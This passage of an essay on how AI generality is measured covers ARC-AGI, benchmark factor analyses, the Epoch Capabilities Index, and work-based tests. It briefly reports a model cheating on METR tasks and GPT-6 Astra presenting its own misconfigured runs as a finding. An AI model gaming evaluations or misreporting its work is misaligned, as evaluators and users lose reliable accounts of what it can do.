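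In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 5 percent. Unlike such models, o3 produced a long chain of reasoning before it answered. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains, with a second model judging which were promising. (He and Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize foundation to run the test.) He called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but said o3 was not AGI because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

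OpenAI had trained this o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, which the rules allowed. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it was unclear how much the training had helped. The o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 was a different model, and it scored 53 percent at a medium setting. Even so, the jump was good evidence about the method of having models reason at length. Seven months after the jump, models that use this method won olympiad gold with little help from colored-grid puzzles.

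### Harder puzzles, then games

ARC Prize has since released two more versions. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but combines several rules in one puzzle, or makes each step depend on the result of the one before. The designers did this partly because brute-force search had solved about half of the original hidden puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or how to win. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each level is scored by comparing the number of actions a system takes, *a*, with the number a typical successful person takes on a first attempt, *h*:

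level score = (h / a)²

If people need 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25 percent and one that needs 100 scores 1 percent. The designers cap the credit for using fewer actions than people and give later levels more weight. Counting actions brings the test closer to Chollet's definition, because every action gives the player some experience of the game.

The table combines the designers' papers with the scores to November 20, 2026, in ARC Prize's *Results*.

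| Version | Human results | Best early machine score | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | People solved 66% of the test grids they tried | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | At least two of ten people finished each game | 0.5% (March 2026) | 100% |

ARC Prize often states that people can solve 100 percent of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, meaning that at least two testers solved each item. A typical person would not necessarily get everything right. On ARC-AGI-2, the best models now score well above the average tester.

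Costs have also fallen sharply. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for late 2025, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives some for mid-2026.

| System | Test | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview with more computing | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, mid-2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | 92.5% | $2.33 |
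| Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with added software | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, mid-2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 72% | $2.74 |

ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 for each of the original puzzles, so o3's best score cost about 900 times as much as human work. Eighteen months later, a better score cost less than half as much as a person. (The o3 costs are estimates, and Chollet and Knoop's 2025 paper puts them several times higher.)

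### The jump on ARC-AGI-3

In early July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on what information it could retain between moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other setup, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Astra scored at least 96.7 percent with this software at every level of reasoning effort, so most of its trouble in the standard setup probably came from losing earlier conclusions. The 62.7 percent score is fairer to compare with the launch scores, and it is still more than 100 times the best of them.

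With the better memory, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average, so it did not win by trying everything. It kept notes on the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its planned moves, in a compact notation it invented as it played. ARC Prize had wrongly expected machines to need much more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. But the 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they tried, plus a small bonus for each one they finished.

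### Training for the format

Chollet's own argument gives a reason to distrust high scores. Developers who know a test's format can train a model to do well on it without ever seeing the hidden puzzles. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes a simple way to do this. A model invents and solves new puzzles in the same format, a program checks every answer, as it can with proofs in Lean, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of such puzzles, a "new" one will closely resemble something from training. In the formula, P has gone up and D has gone down, so the same score represents less intelligence.

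The designers believe that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, they gave it grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colors. The model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)," and green is the color ARC uses for 3. This shows that the model had learned from ARC material, but it could have picked up the color code without special training, because people discuss the puzzles widely online. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell how much the exposure raised its score.

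GPT-5.6 got 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8 percent on the newer ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar games. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 78.1 percent and 5.8 percent on the same two tests, respectively. These gaps suggest that high scores on ARC-AGI-2 don't reflect a general ability to learn unfamiliar tasks. However, the games also require exploration and a long memory, which may explain part of the gap.

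For ARC-AGI-3, the designers tried to make preparation harder. They published only 25 games and held back 110, which are more difficult and deliberately different from the public ones. They rejected a new game if one program could solve both it and an existing game and was less than half as long as two separate programs. They decided not to report scores on the public games, because people can tailor a system to them. In one early trial, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on one game without help and 97.1 percent with software that researchers at Duke University had based on a few public games. On another game, it scored zero with or without that software.

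These precautions make Astra's result better evidence of generality than a high score on ARC-AGI-2. But a company could still train a model on millions of invented games, and ARC Prize's report gives no details of how Astra was trained. By November, models from Google and Anthropic had also scored above 97 percent. Several companies may have built more general systems, or all of them may have prepared for a famous test. Unfamiliar tasks in an unannounced format would help distinguish these explanations.

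### Unequal starting points

A different criticism is that the puzzles favor human vision. People see colored shapes, whereas ARC Prize gives models lists of numbers. With 1 for blue and 2 for red, the test grid in the invented puzzle becomes [[1, 0, 0, 2], [0, 0, 0, 2]]. Most people could still solve the puzzle in this form, but they would struggle with a list of 900 numbers.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tested this idea on three sets of similar puzzles, shown to models as pictures. They had a model describe each picture separately, so that the descriptions couldn't reveal the rule. Models did much better when they received these descriptions along with the pictures. A weak model with a strong model's descriptions did nearly as well as the strong model alone. The researchers also read through the models' reasoning and traced about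 80 percent of the failures to misperceived pictures.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) extends the criticism to ARC-AGI-3. In its experiment, a model that had failed a level could plan its moves after receiving a written briefing. However, this was a single trial, and the briefing also explained the game's mechanics, which players are supposed to discover for themselves. The designers reply that Opus 4.6 could not have scored 97.1 percent with the Duke software if it couldn't read the grids. That is a fair answer for that game, but perception could still have been the obstacle in others.

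*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compares testing language models on ARC to giving a visual intelligence test to someone with impaired vision. It also argues against Chollet by citing his own recommendation to compare only systems with similar prior knowledge.

The criticism suggests that the low scores of 2025 understated how well models could reason. It can't explain the high scores of 2026, when unequal starting points favored the models instead. ARC-AGI-3 counts a player's actions, which roughly measures E, but ignores P. Astra needed about half as many actions as people did, but it had learned from far more text than any person could read, probably including descriptions of thousands of games. Nobody has measured how much it already knew, so by Chollet's definition the result doesn't show that it learns more efficiently than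 people.

### When nobody can write the next test

Even a perfectly fair version of ARC would be a single test, so a machine's success at it would be one more milestone that might not indicate general ability. In 2019, Chollet suggested that a program able to solve ARC at a human level could learn a wide range of other tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this claim highly speculative and compared it to Allen Newell's earlier hopes for chess.

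*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, cites the rapid solution of ARC-AGI-3 as a sign that AGI is here. But Forrester defines this first stage of AGI as a system that works within a specific domain under close supervision, which would not qualify as general under most other definitions. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress toward generalization but not proof of AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

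More broadly, the designers reply that they never meant any single version to be final. They plan to keep writing tests that are easy for people and hard for machines. Chollet proposed in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when writing such tests becomes "simply impossible." Writing new tests avoids much of the problem of training for a format, because developers can't prepare for a test that nobody has thought of yet. It also produces a record of how long each gap between people and machines lasts. The first version was five years old when o3 reached 87.5 percent on it. Claude Fable 5 had passed that level on ARC-AGI-2 by June 2026, at most fifteen months after the test's release, and Astra passed it on ARC-AGI-3 about six months after that test came out.

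Chollet's proposal is harder to apply than it sounds. If designers failed to find new tests, they might only have run out of ideas. A single odd weakness, like people's susceptibility to visual illusions, would also keep a system from counting as AGI even if it did nearly everything else well. By this standard AGI has not arrived, since even the best models still consistently miss some of the simple questions in Humanity's First Exam. Yet ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself. Most people would find those very hard, so a machine's failure at them would not reveal a task that is easy for people but hard for AI, which is the kind of gap Chollet describes.

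## Measures that combine many tests

A model may score high on one test, such as ARC-AGI, because it was prepared for that test. So researchers also compare many models on many tests, to see whether the models that do well on one do well on the rest. If they do, a single number can summarize most of the results, as *g* does for people's scores on mental tests. A model with a record score on one test would then probably do well on the others too, though the record would not show that the model is general.

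### Extracting a general factor

Suppose four language models take three tests and get these percentage scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 60 |

The usual method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation among the models as possible:

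1. Put the tests on a common scale. Each test here has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 22.4, so D's 80 in mathematics becomes (80 − 50) ÷ 22.4, or 1.34.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. It is 0.8 for mathematics and coding, 0.8 for mathematics and translation, and 0.6 for coding and translation.
3. Find the weights that make the weighted sum vary most from model to model, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. They are 0.61 for mathematics and 0.56 for each of the others.
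4. Divide the variance of this sum, 2.47, by the total variance. Each test contributes 1 to the total, so the result is 2.47 ÷ 3, or 82 percent.

D's score on this general factor is 0.61 × 1.34 + 0.56 × 1.34 + 0.56 × 0.45, or about 1.8. C gets 1.3, B gets −1.3 and A gets −1.8. These four numbers reproduce most of the table, but they hide the fact that C translates better than D. A second component, which contrasts coding with translation, accounts for another 13 percent. (Many studies use factor analysis instead, which tries to separate what the tests share from what is peculiar to each one, so percentages from the two methods are only roughly comparable.)

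Halving every score in the table would leave all the correlations unchanged, and the factor would still account for 82 percent of the variance. A strong general factor therefore shows that models rank in a similar order on different tests, but not that any model does well on them.

### Studies of language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first such analysis of language models, according to the 2026 study *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Burnell and colleagues compared 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one, which they interpreted as comprehension, predicting the next word, and reasoning. The factors were only partly correlated (0.22 to 0.51). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting the next word. With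 so few models, the three-factor description fit the data rather poorly.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample and got a different result. They started with 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. Scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning were all positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. They had expected four narrower factors under the general factor, matching categories from research on human intelligence, but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

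The correlations were so high partly because the tests were alike. None of them measured spatial ability, for instance. But Ilić and Gignac point out that even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate with one another at only 0.55 to 0.60.

Three studies from 2026 also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* covers the most models of the three, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* covers only cybersecurity. For *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer collected results for 39 models, but only 19 had scores on all five main tests. Epoch AI ran a similar analysis on a more varied set of tests for *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

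| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 33% for the largest factor | Two, with 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | One, for knowledge and reading |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% | None |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | A weak one, with 7% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | 95% | None |
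| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Tests created since 2023 | About half | One borderline factor |

The share depends heavily on which tests and models a study includes. It is highest when all the tests come from one field, and much lower in Epoch AI's analysis, which includes tests of office work, video, and computer games. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores.

Models that are good at multi-step computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics score high on the borderline factor in Epoch AI's data. A colleague of the analyst immediately recognized this profile as Claude's, and the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models.

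Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. On four tests, it accounted for 92 percent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length appeared. The later group contained just four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. Random scores for four models on four tests would produce a first component that accounts for roughly 60 percent of the variance, so the 64 percent figure is almost no evidence of a decline.

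### What a strong factor allows us to predict

Among language models, these correlations do let us predict results on one test from results on another. With a correlation of 0.73, the best prediction for a model in the top 2 percent on one test is that it will be in about the top 7 percent on another. So a language model that sets a record in mathematics will probably do well at coding and science too, but we shouldn't expect it to set records there.

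A model that is unusually good at one thing for its release date also tends to be unusually good at others. Release dates have to be accounted for because models from 2025 beat models from 2022 at nearly everything, so almost any two tests will be correlated if the sample covers several years. Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores on each test by release date, then looked only at how far each model was above or below the line. The correlations among the five tests were still all positive and averaged 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77 percent of the variance.

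How well this works depends on which tests we compare. After the correction for time, scores on school arithmetic problems had a correlation of 0.90 with scores on writing short programs, but only 0.47 with scores on graduate-level science. Epoch AI compared a wider set of 17 tests without correcting for time, and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories.

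### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Comparing models released years apart is difficult because few of them have taken the same tests. Developers stop reporting a test once most models get nearly everything right, and the tests that replace it are too hard for older models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced a way to link the results. If one model has taken tests 1 and 2, and another has taken tests 2 and 3, their scores on test 2 link all three tests.

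The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method to put models and tests on a single scale. It works somewhat like chess ratings, except that the models' opponents are tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. The calculation estimates all the values of C, D and α together to best fit all the scores.

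Two tests can have the same difficulty and very different slopes. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. The formula gives these expected scores:

| Test | Model at 140 | Model at 150 | Model at 169 | Model at 174 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 39% | 59% | 87% | 91% |
| ARC-AGI | 25% | 72% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

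ARC-AGI separates the first two models better, but it can hardly distinguish the last two, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests.

Epoch AI arbitrarily set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, up from the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, described Fable 5.2 and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the top two models on the index.

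According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At the recent rate, Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra equals about four months of progress. Fable 5.2's score was above the trend, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point.

The index is a good check on milestones, because a model trained for one famous test would gain little on the others. But we can't use it to judge how close a model is to AGI, because no score on its scale corresponds to a typical adult. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) explains that the index measures how difficult tasks are for other language models, not for people.

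### Why the scores rise together

The general factor may partly reflect how much developers spend, because larger models cost more to train and tend to score higher on it. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between this score and a model's number of parameters, so size accounts for about 29 percent of the variation in scores. Correcting for release date doesn't remove this effect, because companies often release large and small models in the same month.

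Whether this undermines the factor depends on how a company spends the money. If it trains a bigger model on the same text and the new model is better at everything, the spending has produced a general improvement. If it buys forty sets of training exercises, one for each test, the scores will rise together just as closely, but each gain will come from separate work.

Epoch AI calls these the "deep" and "contingent" explanations, and notes that benchmark scores look about the same under both, so the correlation favors neither. The Claude-like second factor is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become equally strong in advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy investment in specialized training data may be stronger evidence, although such training might also transfer well. The transfer experiments on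 small models suggest that both explanations are partly right.

One way to find out would be to test models on something unusual that nobody had trained them for, and see whether the general factor predicts the results. Epoch AI points out that outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could bias the choice of tests.

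A surprising result in mathematics is a reason to expect improvement in fields that developers have neglected if the deep explanation is right, but only in fields where they have also invested if the contingent explanation is right. In the second case, the usual correlations might fail for a model whose developer had put most of its effort into mathematics. That possibility matters for the unreleased model behind OpenAI's October results, because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the model, and the studies in the table mostly cover models built for general use.

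### Systems and abilities that the samples leave out

All these studies compare language models with one another, but including a single specialist can reverse the correlation between two tests. If we add a chess test to the invented table and models A to D score 5, 10, 15 and 20 on it, the correlation between mathematics and chess is exactly 1. If we then add a chess engine that scores 100 at chess and 0 on everything else, the correlation falls to −0.6.

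This result depends on the chess test. If we add the engine but leave out the chess test, the correlation between mathematics and coding rises from 0.8 to 0.9, because the engine does equally badly at both. A study can therefore make a general factor look stronger by including narrow systems without testing them on what they do well.

The ECI excludes such systems by design. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 percent, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model can get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Excluding these systems is reasonable in an index for comparing language models, but it means we can't use the general factor to argue that a milestone always indicates broad ability, because the factor comes from systems that were already broad.

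The studies also can't detect an ability that nobody tests. Ilić and Gignac found no established tests of short-term memory for language models, and nobody compared the models on processing speed. Adding a test that every model fails completely would have no effect on the factor, because a correlation requires scores that differ. Suppose that no language model could learn a job over several months. The general factor could still account for 90 percent of the variance in the other tests, and the statistics would not show the shared weakness.

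### Averages and profiles

An overall score can also hide differences that the tests do measure. Epoch AI calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, keeping each test's difficulty and slope the same but using only the scores from one field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. A company that used the overall scores to choose a model for programming would have picked the one with the lower software engineering score.

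These differences are small, but in principle they can be enormous. Suppose two systems each have ten abilities, which we score from 0 to 100:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 90 on all ten abilities | 100 on nine, 0 on one |
| Average | 90 | 90 |
| Weakest ability | 90 | 0 |
| Chance of finishing a project that needs all ten | 35% | 0% |
| Chance of finishing a project that needs only System 2's nine strengths | 39% | 100% |

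The last two rows assume that each score is the chance of getting one part of the project right and that the parts are independent. System 2 is better for a project that avoids its weakness, but useless if the project depends on that ability. Since the definitions of AGI require a system to do most of what people can do, a system's weakest abilities matter more under these definitions than its average suggests.

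Reporting only the worst score would solve this problem but create another, because one badly designed test could then determine the result. Hernández-Orallo mentions intermediate choices, such as the median or the 10th percentile. He also warns that any combined score requires comparable units. If one test runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10,000, the second will dominate the average.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, gives a system a score for each of ten abilities as well as a total. It takes the abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities. The ten, which count for 10 percent each, are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A system that matched a well-educated adult in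 all ten would score 100 percent.

In 2025, "A Definition of AGI" gave GPT-4 a total of 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. GPT-5 had the full 10 points for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 for vision and none for storing long-term memories. Both models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, so these totals do not describe the current state of AI. The paper also warned that a total can mislead, because a system with 90 percent overall and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

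Mathematics can contribute at most 10 points, and GPT-5 already had all of them, so neither an olympiad gold medal nor a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would directly raise a model's total. This cap is sensible for a measure of breadth, but it means the total doesn't reflect any evidence a superhuman result might provide about the method that produced it.

Categories from human psychology may also not suit machines. Ilić and Gignac looked for four of these categories in the scores of 591 models and could not separate them as the theory predicts. The categories may still be useful as a checklist, since memory matters for many jobs whether or not it forms a separate factor in machines. By using them, testers at least look at abilities that most collections of tests leave out.

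Morris and colleagues, whose median and 99th-percentile standards for AGI appeared earlier, separate performance from generality in a different way. Their *Levels of AGI* grid has a row for each level of performance and two columns, one for narrow systems and one for general ones. These are some of the examples they gave in 2023:

| Level | Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People doing tasks through an online platform |
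| 1, emerging | At least equal to an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, competent | At least the median skilled adult | Voice assistants | None yet |
| 3, expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None yet |
| 4, exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None yet |

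Many reactions to milestones mistake strong narrow performance for progress toward generality, and the grid separates the two. Deep Blue's victory placed it near the bottom of the narrow column, where the best performances are, but put nothing in the general column. ChatGPT was in the general column even though it performed much worse than Deep Blue did at chess.

A general system's level depends on how well it does most cognitive tasks, so a competent AGI may be superhuman at some tasks and fall short at others. The grid also leaves out physical skills. The exceptional standard that Shah and colleagues use for safety planning covers "a wide range of non-physical tasks," so a system could meet it and still be unable to control a robot that folds laundry. The grid has only two columns, so it can't show a narrow system gradually becoming broader, whereas a profile shows which abilities have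 improved.

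## Performance in paid work and everyday use

Even a detailed profile of abilities comes from tests, and test writers prefer tasks they can state clearly and grade quickly. Clients and employers choose tasks because they need the results. Their instructions are often vague, and a single job may involve reading a drawing, doing some arithmetic, using unfamiliar software and guessing what the client will like. A narrow system is unlikely to succeed at a wide range of such jobs, so success across that range is better evidence of generality than most test records.

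### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures how much freelance work AI can do. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, collected 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of at least 25 each. An AI agent, a model that can use software and take many steps on its own, attempts each project from start to finish. Human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

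The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives these results:

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with the Claude Cowork software | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

*Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) dates the last result to July 2026. By then, Fable 5 could solve most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but it still failed about five in six freelance projects. Anthropic has since released two newer versions, which may do better.

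Sehwag, a researcher on the index, said in HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* that agents can complete parts of a project but mostly can't complete all of it reliably. For example, an agent might design an attractive window with the wrong dimensions, which no client would pay for.

Suppose, for illustration, that every project has 20 parts, each with the same chance of success, and that one bad part makes the whole project fail. An agent with an automation rate of 2.5 percent would then get each part right 83 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 16.1 percent would do so 91 percent of the time. An agent that got each part right 97 percent of the time would complete more than half of the projects. An agent with a low automation rate can therefore still do much of the work well, and a modest improvement on each part can raise the rate very quickly.

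### Office work and expert judges

GDPval, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues built at OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Experts compare a model's output, such as a report, with a human professional's and choose the better one. In 2025 the best models were approaching the professionals' standard. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* says they passed it soon afterward, and takes this as a sign that GDPval has the same problem as most other benchmarks. If matching experts on GDPval meant that AI could do these 44 jobs, the effect on employment should have been enormous.

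The judges' tastes blur the comparison. Justified Posteriors, an economics podcast, notes that two human experts agreed on which product was better only 70 percent of the time. Suppose one product really is better and each expert independently recognizes it with probability *q*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.7

This gives a *q* of about 0.82, so a model's win rate would range from 18 percent if its work was always worse to 82 percent if it was always better. An average win rate also counts a catastrophic error the same as any other loss. In 2.7 percent of the tasks that the AI lost, it had made such an error, for example by insulting a customer or recommending fraud.

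Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval and gives models chess-style ratings. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, nine more than the next model, so it should win about 51 percent of comparisons between the two. But these ratings compare models only with one another, so they don't measure how far any model is from a human professional.

In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar test. They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so they think even very high scores would not show that AI could do a whole profession. One of the hosts of Justified Posteriors makes the related point that much office work consists of coordinating with other people, and writing a report is only one part of it.

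Results also depend on which kinds of work the testers pick. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, chose 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design, law and biology, and left out others, such as real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on their 206 tasks but did badly at software engineering, a field where language models are usually strong.

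*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, suggests that AI is improving across a broad range of work. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on over 6,000 job tasks. The results showed mainly gradual improvement at most tasks, rather than sudden mastery of small groups of them. A new record in one field is therefore unlikely to mean that AI has made a sudden leap at work in general. However, the study covered only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, which leaves out the work where AI is most likely to be stuck.

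### Time horizons

Another approach is to ask how long a task AI can complete. A time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the length of task at which a model should succeed with a given probability. The length is the time a human expert needs, so it measures difficulty and not how long the model works. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, fits a curve to each model's results on tasks that mostly involve software. In simplified form:

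chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon for a 50 percent chance of success, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is eight hours and β is 1, the model will succeed at two-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. It will reach 99 percent only on tasks that take a person less than five minutes, and that limit would matter much more than the eight-hour horizon to an employer who can't check the work.

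A task's length also only partly determines its difficulty. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that time horizons for software tasks had doubled every seven months, and perhaps every four months in 2024. Other fields showed similar growth from very different starting points. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were up to 100 times shorter than those for software or science questions. That gap has probably narrowed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a recent test of computer use, but converting that score into a horizon would require knowing how long each task takes people.

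METR's tasks have become too easy to measure the newest models well. METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. The site also reports that METR could not settle on a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

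Even a reliable eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do a day of anyone's job. METR compares models with people new to the project, and an experienced employee would often finish sooner. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* argues that horizons are specific to a field, and that this is the most important reason many one-hour and even ten-minute tasks remain unautomated. A long horizon in software is good evidence about software but weak evidence about work without clear instructions or an automatic check.

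### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI tried to approximate ordinary employment more closely by testing models on its own work. Its researchers Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design, as Mantell and Stewart describe in the October 23, 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. The models had one attempt at each task, without human help.

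*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the standards that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. This doesn't mean that they could do 65 percent of the work, because Epoch AI would have rejected every product or sent it back for changes, and the standards they met may have been the easier ones.

The models' mistakes were often mistakes of judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but made a chart so crowded that readers would have struggled to understand it. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the goal was clear.

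In November 2026 Hong tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, then the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the standard for an employee at one small research organization, so a top score on a general index did not guarantee acceptable work there.

The test's design makes AI look somewhat less useful than it is. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and the organization now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models master, the test will always consist of tasks they fail. A fairer measure of progress would also count the work that employees have already handed over to AI.

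### Mollick's jagged AGI

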